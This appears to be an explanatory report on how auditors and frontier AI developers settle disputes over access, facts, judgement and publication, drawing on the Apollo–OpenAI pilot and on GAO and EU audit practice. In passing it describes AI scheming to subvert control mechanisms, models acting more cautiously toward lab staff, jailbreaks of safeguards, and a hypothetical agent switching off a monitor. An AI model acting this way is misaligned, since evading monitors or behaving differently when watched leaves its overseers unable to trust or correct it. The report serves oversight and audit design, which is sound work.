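# Resolving disputes between auditors and AI developers without delaying the audit

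## AI audits and why disagreements stall them

In an audit of a frontier AI developer, outsiders use non-public information to check the company's claims about the safety and security of its systems. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. In the paper's scheme, auditors verify particular claims, such as how much computing power went into training, and evaluate the company's systems and practices against a standard, which may be a law, an industry norm or the company's own safety policy. Audits cover misuse by criminals, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of the model, harms such as emotional dependence on AI, and how the company decides that a system is fit to release. They also cover models that only the company's own staff use.

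An AI audit depends on what Brundage and colleagues call "deep, secure access to non-public information". The developer owns that information and signs the contract that gives the auditor access, which usually also governs what the auditor may publish. So when the two disagree about a finding, the one contesting it is often the developer, which holds the evidence and can halt the audit by responding slowly, without refusing any request.

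### Who audits, and who lets the auditor in

Auditing in this full sense did not yet exist when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. One of the closest examples they cited was a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. The review was done by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Others in the field in 2026 include Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and has had a dispute with OpenAI; Transluce, an independent non-profit laboratory; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose pre-release tests have found faults that developers then fixed. Firms from older assurance fields such as cybersecurity also want to do this work. Some of these organizations call themselves evaluators or assessors, but "auditor" here covers all of them because they have the same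 relationship to the developer.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. The Forum says developers engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce a meaningful signal, but the developer judges what counts as meaningful. The developer also chooses the auditor, negotiates a confidential one-off contract, controls access and sometimes pays for the audit. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when an audit firm depends on a few large clients for its income. However, listed companies must have their accounts audited, whereas most AI developers can still decline an audit.

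The less an auditor takes on trust, the more information it has to request, and the developer can contest each request. Brundage and colleagues grade this trust in four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which is roughly the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. They loosely estimate that this costs $300,000 to $600,000 for an engagement of several weeks to a few months. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more non-public information and less trust, at an estimated $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4, which aim to catch deliberate deception, are not yet feasible.

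### From scoping to follow-up

An audit has roughly seven stages: scoping, access, testing, draft findings, the developer's reply, the report and follow-up. At each stage, the auditor needs something from the developer.

During scoping, the two sides must agree on which risks, systems and standards the audit covers. If the developer refuses to include, for example, models in internal use, the auditor can withdraw or accept the gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report of narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the danger is real enough. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen the scope during the audit, because important problems may surface only once the work has begun. That is sensible, but it means that scoping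 disputes can also arise partway through.

An auditor may need access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a version without its safety guardrails, incident reports, records of computing use, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. The developer can withhold any of these, often for legitimate reasons such as trade secrets, privacy law, or export controls that restrict what foreign nationals may see. It can also provide exactly what was requested and still leave the auditor unable to do the work. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors "need access to people, primarily".

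Once testing starts, the auditor depends on the developer for computing power, technical help and quick answers to follow-up questions, so a slow answer has much the same effect as a refusal. The developer also controls which version of the model the auditor sees, and an update halfway through can leave the auditor with results for a version that has been replaced. Repeating a test is also hard. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication may require a near-identical model and complete documentation of the original procedure, which are often difficult to get, and that frontier models do not give the same output every time.

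According to Krywko, Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and answer employees of AI laboratories somewhat more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but a developer's staff could still rerun an auditor's test and honestly report that they could not reproduce the result.

The auditor then shows the developer its draft findings. A developer that objects may say the auditor has missed context that is confidential. It may also ask for the exact test questions. The auditor has reason to withhold these, because the developer could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view or retain test material without the auditor's consent. Each side can therefore be asking for evidence that the other has good reason to withhold.

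The developer can also withhold its reply, which blocks the report if the contract requires a reply first and sets no deadline for it. Once the report is ready, the developer can refuse consent to publish it or make consent conditional on redacting passages. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full text to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators, and giving outsiders a summary that the auditor attests is fair. The two sides can still disagree about that summary even if they agree on every finding.

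Follow-up means checking that the developer has fixed the problems the auditor found, and that the audit's conclusions still hold after later changes. The auditor therefore needs notice of those changes and renewed access. The developer also decides whether to hire the auditor again, and the prospect of losing that work may soften the auditor's judgement long before the follow-up stage. Brundage and colleagues recognise that paying the auditor regardless of the result does not remove this pressure.

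### Why delay costs more than in a financial audit

A financial auditor examines a year that has already closed. If the auditor and the finance director argue for three weeks over the value of a subsidiary, the accounts don't change in the meantime, so the eventual answer still applies to them.

Unlike a financial audit of a past year, an AI audit examines a system that can keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the assessment may mislead within days or weeks, because the company adjusts the model or the software around it, or because people start using it differently. They want each finding to state the conditions on which it rests, such as the model version and the safety configuration, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. This rule protects readers from relying on outdated findings, but it also gives developers a reason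 to stall. A developer that contests a finding for long enough may never have to answer it, because the version at issue will have gone out of service.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on the first of the month. Twelve days before, the auditor reports in draft that a safeguard against cyberattacks fails under pressure. The developer replies that the auditor tested an outdated configuration and promises to send the logs. The logs take a week to arrive, the two sides spend another week arguing about redactions, and the model is released before anyone has settled which configuration the auditor tested. The auditor may still publish the report, and it may be right, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release. If the model has been updated since, the developer can also truthfully say that the finding describes a version nobody uses.

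Some findings go out of date more slowly. Brundage and colleagues vary the frequency of audits by subject: yearly or half-yearly for governance and safety culture, a fresh review for each release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring for a deployed system's day-to-day behaviour. A two-month dispute procedure would be tolerable for a finding about how the board oversees risk, but useless for one about a safeguard already in use. A single deadline for all disputes would therefore work badly.

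Delay hurts the auditor more than the developer. The auditor has scarce specialists sitting idle on a budget meant for a few weeks, while the developer can go on building and selling. This would change only if the developer had to wait for the report before release. Resolving disputes quickly also carries risks. A wrong finding about a security flaw can badly damage a company, and Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor might fear a lawsuit if even a good-faith report caused a backlash against a product or a fall in the share price. A fast procedure that gave the developer no hearing would only move the dispute into court.

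### The January 2026 proposal

Brundage and colleagues address these disagreements briefly, under the heading of procedural fairness. At defined points in the audit, the developer can correct factual errors in draft findings, supply evidence the auditor missed, and comment on preliminary conclusions. The auditor documents these responses and, where appropriate, includes them in the final record, so that readers can see the objections and how the auditor assessed them. Disputes the two sides still cannot settle go to a higher decision-maker, through a process that must not "significantly delay or obstruct" the work as a whole. The paper's only example of such a process is arbitration, in which an independent person or panel whom both sides have agreed to accept makes a final and binding decision.

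Many disputes about findings could end at the middle step, because the two sides no longer need to agree once the developer's objection is on the record. A written objection doesn't give the auditor a missing log file, however, so for disputes about access the paper recommends rapid escalation and independent mediation, in which a neutral third party helps the two sides reach agreement but doesn't decide the dispute. If a developer refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning that the refusal counts against the company's claim, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. Disputes over redaction would also go to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists.

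The proposal does not specify who would arbitrate. The paper refers to institutions it discusses elsewhere, chiefly an oversight body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies. But that body is itself only a recommendation, and its suggested tasks (setting standards, accrediting auditors, inspecting their work, and fining them) do not include hearing complaints about findings or refused requests. The proposal also sets no deadline, using only words like "rapidly" and "significantly", and ordinary commercial arbitration can take longer than an entire level 1 audit.

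It is harder to decide whether an arbitrator's rulings should be binding. The power to order a developer to hand over records would strengthen the audit, but the power to order an auditor to rewrite a conclusion would undo the independence that Brundage and colleagues insist on elsewhere in the paper. They do not choose between these powers. They also leave open whether, during a dispute, testing continues, the draft finding stands, and the developer may release the model. The adverse inference comes closest to an interim rule, since an auditor can draw it without waiting for anyone's decision. However, it depends on whether the developer's justification was adequate, and a developer with a plausible security reason will contest that.

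The paper sets out a long-term vision rather than a rulebook. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and none lists a frontier developer as an affiliation. It shows what would-be auditors and sympathetic researchers think is fair, but developers had not yet agreed to any of it.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. To make a slowdown verifiable, Krywko reports, Amodei proposed embedded assessment, in which auditors would work on the developer's premises and in its systems. At Anthropic, they would have the right to publish, and their access would be comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding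 merely because it was unfavourable.

Embedding would ease several of the blockages at the access stage, since an auditor who works in the building can put questions to staff directly. The critics Krywko spoke to saw other problems. Chiodo thought that auditors who socialise with staff would find it hard to criticise them, and that a right to redact undermined the audit from the start. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo's objection to redaction goes too far, since some details of a security flaw plainly should stay private. But Edwards has identified the weak point, because "proprietary" is vague enough for a company to apply it to the passage that makes a finding unfavourable. The pledge, as reported, names nobody to decide whether a company has done this.

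Seventeen days later, the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though later White House documents list SpaceX instead of xAI. The accord has four layers, according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026). Each company is to run internal controls on its models, give an internal team the power to check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President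 Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The accord, as webindia123 reports its terms, has no provision for disputes between auditor and developer. Its call for robust processes to resolve issues promptly refers to faults in the technology. It states no right for the auditor to obtain particular evidence or to publish. The closest thing to a forum is the board committee, whose members are directors of the company under audit. Desai adds that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, and says it will likely be tested when an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability and the developer disputes it or pushes to narrow the scope. Desai's remedy is an evaluator free to stand by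 the evidence, but this still leaves no one to decide between the two sides.

In December, the six companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to have" the board committee meet by the January date, according to the White House wording carried by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor hired on 31 December may have to negotiate its scope a month before the standards are due. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date binds anyone to finish. A developer could hire its auditor on 31 December, argue about access until the summer and still have met the hiring deadline. Any rule against such a delay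 has to come from the audit contract, from a developer's own procedure such as OpenAI's dispute protocol, or from the audit laws that some US states and the EU have begun to write.

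## What auditors and developers disagree about

A rule against delay has to suit the type of disagreement. If an auditor and a developer disagree about which version of a model was tested, an engineer with the right log can settle it in an afternoon. They may also disagree about whether a promise of "employee-like access" includes the company's internal chat, or whether twenty bad transcripts in a million make a model unsafe, and logs cannot settle those questions.

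Disputes between auditors and developers fall into five kinds. Disputes over access and scope concern what the auditor may see and test, whom it may question, and which systems the audit covers. Disputes of fact concern whether something happened, such as whether a monitor flagged a particular transcript. In disputes of judgement, the two sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether the test method was sound, how serious a fault is, or whether the evidence is enough to support the conclusion. Disputes over meaning concern what a commitment or standard requires. Disputes over publication concern what outsiders may read, and when.

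| Dispute over | What settles it | How soon | Who prevails if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and scope | The text of the audit contract | Within days, because testing waits for the answer | The developer, which keeps the evidence |
| Fact | A log, or a rerun of the test | Before the log or the model version disappears | The side that holds the evidence, usually the developer |
| Judgement | Expertise | Before any decision that rests on the finding; otherwise it can stay open | The auditor, if it controls the text of its report |
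| Meaning | Interpretation of the words and their purpose | Before the developer acts on its own reading | The developer, which acts first |
| Publication | A weighing of the harm from disclosure against the harm from secrecy | Before the publication date, or before release if the finding bears on it | The developer if the contract requires its consent, otherwise the auditor |

The deadlines depend on what each dispute holds up. They are shortest for disputes over access, because the auditor can do nothing useful while it waits, and longest for disputes of judgement, because a report can include both views. The last column matters more than the deadlines because it shows who gains from silence. This is usually the developer, since the auditor gains only in disputes of judgement and, under some contracts, of publication. Each side therefore has a reason to label the same dispute as a type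 in which it gains from silence.

### The Apollo Research pilot at OpenAI

The dispute between Apollo Research and OpenAI began with a broad promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei proposed embedded assessment at Anthropic. Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI named its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

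Apollo's part was to last four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo described a team of six working inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". The team would investigate scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and in particular whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. It had four questions:

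- Does training give models an incentive to subvert those mechanisms?
- Can strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, bring subversion out?
- Have models attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them?
- Would anyone detect the reasoning behind it?

These four questions come from an earlier Apollo paper, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (October 2026). Apollo argued there that a developer must be able to give a confident, reassuring answer to all four to continue developing frontier AI safely.

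Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what OpenAI promised in return. Apollo would assess the four claims in two stages. For the first, it would get "selected" public and unreleased models and training checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). It would also get relevant training data and evaluation results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and the behaviours they had flagged, access to researchers who could explain the context, and computing power to run its own tests.

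EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, so at that point it objected to the terms but had no dispute about how they were being applied.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) includes both statements and reported on 5 December that the talks were continuing.

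Meinke described the full scope and Chen described initial access, so they may have been talking about the same slice of training. If OpenAI plans to give more access later, "full scope" is wrong, and the two sides need to settle when OpenAI will provide the rest. If OpenAI has not committed to anything further, Meinke is right. Staged access is reasonable for a first pilot, since a company may want to see how outsiders handle a few secrets before it shows them more. But Chen's explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement. The list for the first stage includes monitoring systems, as well as models and checkpoints in the plural. OpenAI said explicitly that METR's first phase would focus on a single training run, its largest to date using reinforcement learning (training by reward), but the passage on Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes contains no such limit.

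The slice is also poorly suited to answering the four questions. If Apollo found that one part of one model's training rewarded subversion, that would refute the claim that training gave no incentive for it. If Apollo found nothing there, it would have learned very little about the rest of the training, and nothing about what models did once staff were using them. Access this narrow can therefore reveal a problem but cannot show that there isn't one, which is bad for OpenAI too.

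Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, reached a similar view in a memo that Faisal quotes. It wrote that the access on offer "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". It added that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November, and that the announcement had already fallen short of Altman's pledge. Nightingale is not neutral, because its founder, Sydney Von Arx, had criticised the programme within days of its launch. Still, the memo separates three complaints that are easy to confuse. If OpenAI gave less access than Altman pledged, it broke a public promise, and if it gave less than it announced, it may also have broken its agreement with Apollo. The third complaint is that the access was too limited to answer the four questions, which could be true even if OpenAI broke no commitment.

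The dispute over access involves several disagreements. The first is about what access Apollo has received, which a record of its permissions would settle. The second is about what the agreed scope means. The third is about whether the access is enough for the four questions, which is a matter of judgement, and here Apollo and Nightingale have the stronger argument. The two sides also disagree about whether the access is still undecided. Chen referred to "decision making", which implies that the decision is still OpenAI's to make, whereas Meinke treated the scope as already agreed.

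Meanwhile, the default favours OpenAI. Six people working for four months is about a hundred person-weeks, and if the end date stays fixed, Apollo loses six of them for each week of talks. Apollo has the right to tell the public about the limits it worked under, and Meinke's statement suggests that an auditor with no quicker remedy may have to rely heavily on publicity.

### When a dispute of fact becomes one of judgement

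Disputes of fact should be the easiest to settle because the answer already exists, but in an AI audit it is usually on the developer's computers. Under the Apollo agreement, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and mistaken employees, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate statement out of the findings without disputing it, by declining to attest. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined.

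Auditors' access to employees is limited too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Even so, an employee who thinks a log is misleading has good reason to hesitate to say so with OpenAI present.

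If the auditor cannot get the log or repeat the test, the factual question stays open and the dispute shifts to whether the developer's own evidence is good enough. This happened to the UK AI Security Institute with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards. It said its external red-teaming campaigns, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to help with serious cyberattacks despite its safeguards. The Institute could not properly test that final version.

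Whether the final safeguards worked was a factual question that a rerun would have gone a long way towards answering. Without one, people could only argue about how far to trust OpenAI's account of its red-teaming campaigns. The word "verified" matters here, because a safeguard can block every attack the testers have confirmed and still fail against one that nobody has tried. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That gives too little credit to the campaigns, which do count as evidence, but it correctly implies that the developer's account prevails when an independent auditor cannot run its own test.

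More evidence may not end a dispute of judgement. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI is likely to produce such disputes. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the pilot's task is to review how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend). OpenAI could accept every transcript Transluce cites and still reply that the tests are good enough for the decisions they inform. An outside expert could say which view is better supported, but competent experts will sometimes disagree.

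For that reason, a dispute of judgement seldom needs to be settled. Transluce has editorial control over its report, so it can state its conclusion and OpenAI can state its objection. A deadline matters only when somebody is about to act on the finding. If an auditor finds that a safeguard is too weak for release, the auditor and developer have to settle any disagreement about severity before the release date. Otherwise the developer's view prevails, because the developer ships the product.

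### What a commitment requires

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. The framework is OpenAI's published policy for dangerous capabilities, and it sets thresholds and the protections a model needs once it crosses them. The two sides disagreed about which safeguards the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, not about the threshold, since OpenAI had already treated it as its first model to reach the "High" level in cybersecurity.

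The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring every model at the High level in cybersecurity to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning deception or sabotage of the company's work by the model itself. It concluded that OpenAI had broken its policy by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it read the requirement as applying only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the safeguards were not necessary because its proxy tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

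OpenAI's reading has some merit, because safeguards against a model that acts on its own make most sense for a model that can act on its own for long. But that is a reason to write the condition into the policy, and OpenAI relied on the condition before writing it in. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said that the documents did not look ambiguous. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A similar rule would suit safety frameworks, because the developer writes the text, interprets it and benefits from a lenient interpretation, so without such a rule it gains by writing vaguely.

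The choice of reading also determines what an auditor must examine. If High cyber capability alone triggers the safeguards, the auditor only needs to check whether they were in place. If autonomy matters too, the auditor must assess whether OpenAI's proxy tests measure autonomy well, which takes judgement and far more work. The interpretation therefore has to be settled first, preferably before the release. OpenAI released the model on its own reading, and anyone ruling on the dispute later could only decide whether it should have. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so more than OpenAI's reputation was at stake.

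Official standards leave the same kind of gap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what this means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. An auditor that asks for a model without its safety guardrails and a developer that offers the public version can both claim to be following the code. The contract cannot settle the dispute if it only repeats the code's wording.

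"Employee-like access" is even vaguer. Von Arx told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could see the company's Slack, the messaging system its staff use, and asked people to imagine an employee without it. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It is right about the standards, but that doesn't help its case much, because an ordinary reader knows roughly what an employee can see, and Transluce wrote of its own pilot that the access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

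### Publication

Auditors and developers can still disagree about what to publish after they have settled everything else. Suppose both accept that a model can evade a particular monitor. The auditor wants to explain how, so that readers can judge the evidence, while the developer fears that this will teach others to do it. More testing won't settle this. Someone has to weigh the harm of disclosing the detail against the harm of leaving readers unable to check the finding, and the answer may change once the developer has fixed the fault.

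The principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is ordinary good practice for a security flaw. But if the finding is that the company's tests are poor, there may be nothing for an attacker to exploit, and the delay mainly spares the company embarrassment. Using the same waiting period for both would be too generous to the developer.

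The contract can also settle in advance what the auditor may publish. Transluce has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if the details are harmless. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from the rest of the report. The OpenAI board committee that oversees safety will receive all the findings, including those withheld from the public.

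### Who decides what kind of dispute it is

Suppose an auditor is checking a claim that a developer's models have never tried to evade monitoring while its staff were using them. The auditor finds a transcript in which a coding agent seems to switch off a monitor, and asks for the agent's activity log from that week. The developer refuses, saying the log belongs to a research project outside the audit's scope. The auditor says it cannot reach a conclusion without the log.

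When a developer refuses to give the auditor a log, the outcome depends on how the dispute is classified. If it is treated as a dispute about scope, a lawyer could decide what the contract covers without opening the log, and the developer may well win, particularly if the contract refers to "selected" systems. If it is treated as a dispute of fact, an engineer would open the log and look for when the monitor stopped. If the question is whether the auditor has enough evidence for its conclusion, the auditor decides, and can say that the evidence is insufficient, but still doesn't get the log. If the developer's real worry is secrecy, the two sides might agree that the auditor may read the log in a secure room and publish nothing from it.

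Existing arrangements already treat disputes about access differently from disputes about findings. Brundage and colleagues would send a refused request to mediation but answer a contested finding with a written reply. In the pilot at OpenAI, Transluce can request more access as the work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements about access or redactions then go to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but Transluce decides what the report concludes. If OpenAI refuses to provide a log, it therefore makes the first decision about access, while Transluce makes the first decision about what it can conclude without the log.

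Disputes over scope are easier to resolve once both sides see that they can both be right. A log the auditor requests may fall outside the contract and still be essential to the finding. In that case, the developer breaks no promise by withholding it, and the auditor should decline to confirm the developer's claim. The developer should not be able to withhold the log as out of scope and then present the claim as one the auditor checked.

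The dispute is harder to resolve when the log's relevance depends on its contents, because only the developer has read it and nobody else can check whether it is irrelevant. One remedy is to tie the scope to the claims under audit instead of to a list of systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design of this sort, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. If the claim covers all internal use, a log of internal use is in scope unless the parties expressly excluded it. This leaves less to dispute, although the developer could still deny that the research project counts as internal use.

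Someone therefore has to classify the dispute, but neither side can safely have the final say, because a developer could call every awkward request a matter of scope and an auditor could call every request essential and read whatever it liked. Arbitration has long dealt with a similar problem by usually letting arbitrators rule on whether a dispute falls within their own authority, a ruling that a court can review later. An audit contract could similarly let the auditor choose a provisional label when it raises the dispute, then give a neutral third party a day or two to change it. In the case of the log, the third party could read it privately before deciding.

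The auditor should provisionally decide whether a dispute is about fact or scope, because its mistakes are easier to correct. If the auditor mistakes a question of scope for one of fact, a neutral reviewer spends a day reading a log that the auditor never sees. If the developer makes the opposite mistake, the audit may end before anyone reads the log. The developer can fairly object that even a private reading by a neutral reviewer exposes secrets to one more person. That is a reason to choose and vet the reviewer before the audit starts, since two parties already arguing over a log are unlikely to agree quickly on who should read it.

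## The developer's right to answer draft findings

Many disagreements never need a neutral third party, because the developer can point out a mistake while the report is still a draft. Under a right of reply, the auditor shows the developer the draft finding and must consider its answer before deciding what to publish. A right of approval gives the developer much more power, because the finding stays out of the report until the developer accepts it. The difference matters most when the developer doesn't answer, since the auditor can still publish the finding under a right of reply but not under a right of approval.

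Contracts can blur the difference between a right of reply and a right of approval. OpenAI says it supports outside assessors in publishing detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". That review is a right of reply if OpenAI lists the errors it sees and the assessor decides what to do about them, but a right of approval if the assessor has to wait until OpenAI is satisfied. The first reading fits better with OpenAI's September principles, which, as Constantin reported, call for assessors to "reach their own conclusions" about the company's safeguards. An auditor should still have that reading written into the contract.

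### Why show the developer a draft at all

The argument for a right of reply is that the developer built the system, so it can often see at once that the auditor tested an old version or misread a log. An auditor that never shows the developer its draft gives up the easiest check on its own work.

The argument for letting developers answer draft findings also assumes that a wrong finding hurts both sides. The developer may lose customers over a fault that doesn't exist, and readers will have less trust in the auditor's next report. Both therefore gain from correcting the error before publication, but the developer also gains from removing true findings.

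Readers also benefit when the developer has had a fair chance to reply, because its silence is then some evidence that it had no good answer. Otherwise, they cannot tell from an unanswered finding whether it had one.

These premises justify letting the developer correct the auditor, but not letting it approve the findings. Knowing how a test was configured gives the developer no special authority on how serious a failure is, and the developer has an obvious interest in having the failure judged minor.

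The main objection to sharing a draft is that the developer can press the auditor to change the findings before publication, and an auditor hoping for another contract may give in. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether negative findings were "softened or withheld". Sharing a draft can also lead to endless rounds of revision, because each correction gives the developer new wording to contest.

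A developer that sees draft findings may pressure the auditor to change them, but keeping the draft secret would only delay the argument until after publication, when readers have already relied on any mistakes. Government auditors have long shown their drafts to the bodies they audit, and under their rules they use deadlines and records to limit the pressure. They have an advantage over AI auditors because the agencies they audit don't hire them or choose whether to be audited.

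### Agency comments in the United States

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Under its protocols for those agencies (GAO, 2019), it checks the facts before circulating any written conclusions. After analysing its data, it holds an exit conference with the agency to confirm that the critical facts are current, correct and complete. It may provide a written statement of facts. It may also discuss its preliminary conclusions, but not in writing, so the agency has no wording to negotiate yet.

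GAO then sends the agency the draft report and usually allows 7 to 30 days for comments, depending on when Congress needs the report and how much the two sides have already discussed. The agency must take a single position on the main findings and give reasons for any disagreement. If officials offer further explanations that would materially affect the report, they must supply any supporting documents at the same time so that GAO can verify the explanations. When GAO fears a leak, it can require officials to read the draft in front of GAO staff and return every copy.

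The Yellow Book, GAO's standards for government auditing, covers how auditors should handle an agency's comments on draft findings. According to GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials*, auditors should modify the report if they find the comments valid and supported by "sufficient, appropriate evidence", and otherwise explain in the report why they disagree. They include the agency's written comments or a summary of them. If the comments don't arrive within a reasonable time, the auditors may publish the report without them and say so.

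Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of draft reports*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) may not delay a report because an agency missed the comment period. The head of GAO can allow more than 30 days for comment only if the agency shows that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. The final report must state any significant change to a finding made because of the agency's comments and explain why it was made. Members of Congress who requested the work can ask for the draft, so someone outside both organisations can compare the versions.

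In practice GAO often waits. In February 2025 GAO reported how long the Department of Defense had taken to respond to drafts between May and November 2024, usually against a 30-day deadline:

| Response | Number of reports | Average time | Late | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the draft | 82 | 42 days | 55% | 182 days |
| Review for sensitive information | 33 | 54 days | 88% | 161 days |
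| Review for classified information | 6 | 74 days | 67% | 182 days |

The median time for comments was 33 days, so the typical reply was only slightly late and a few very slow ones raised the average. Extensions helped little. GAO granted them for 38 of the 45 late sets of comments, but the department met the new date for only 13. On one report, it asked for six extensions and missed every new deadline.

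GAO issued only three reports without the department's comments and called this step unusual. It also acknowledged that late responses made it issue reports later than Congress had asked. The law against delay was therefore much weaker in practice than as written, perhaps because GAO will need the same officials' cooperation on its next audit. An AI auditor that hopes to be hired again has even more reason to wait for the developer's comments.

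The department said the biggest cause of the delays was the time its senior leaders took to review responses, so the delays may not have been tactical. A developer whose lawyers and executives all want to see a reply could have the same trouble. Publicity didn't shorten the delays. GAO published four reports on the department's lateness, one every six months, and over the two years they covered, the average time for comments rose from 34 days to 42.

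### Published replies in the European Union

In its yearly audits of EU accounts and spending, the European Court of Auditors checks facts in a separate stage called clearing. It sends its findings to the audited body within eight weeks of finishing an audit visit. The body has four weeks to answer, and the auditors then have four weeks to send back a written analysis of the answer. These steps can take 16 weeks in total, and they come before the members of the Court first read the draft report.

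The Court also writes special reports on particular subjects, and these go through what EU law calls an adversarial procedure, in which the audited institution answers the draft. The European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2018/1046 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) generally allows six weeks for the reply. The reply must address the auditors' observations "directly and exclusively", which keeps out general praise of the institution's work. The six-week period can be suspended in justified cases, for example while the institution waits for information from member states. The Court must then publish the replies with the report, along with a timeline of how it prepared the report. The whole process should generally take no more than 13 months.

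At the European Court of Auditors, auditors and officials meet after the reply. The auditors then send the revised text to the chamber, the group of Court members who adopt the report. The Court's *From draft report to discharge* recommends sending it with every change tracked and a note explaining the substantial ones. Under the Court's rules (European Court of Auditors, 2021), it can publish the report without a reply that misses the deadline. The rules also let it add its own comments on a reply, but it seldom does.

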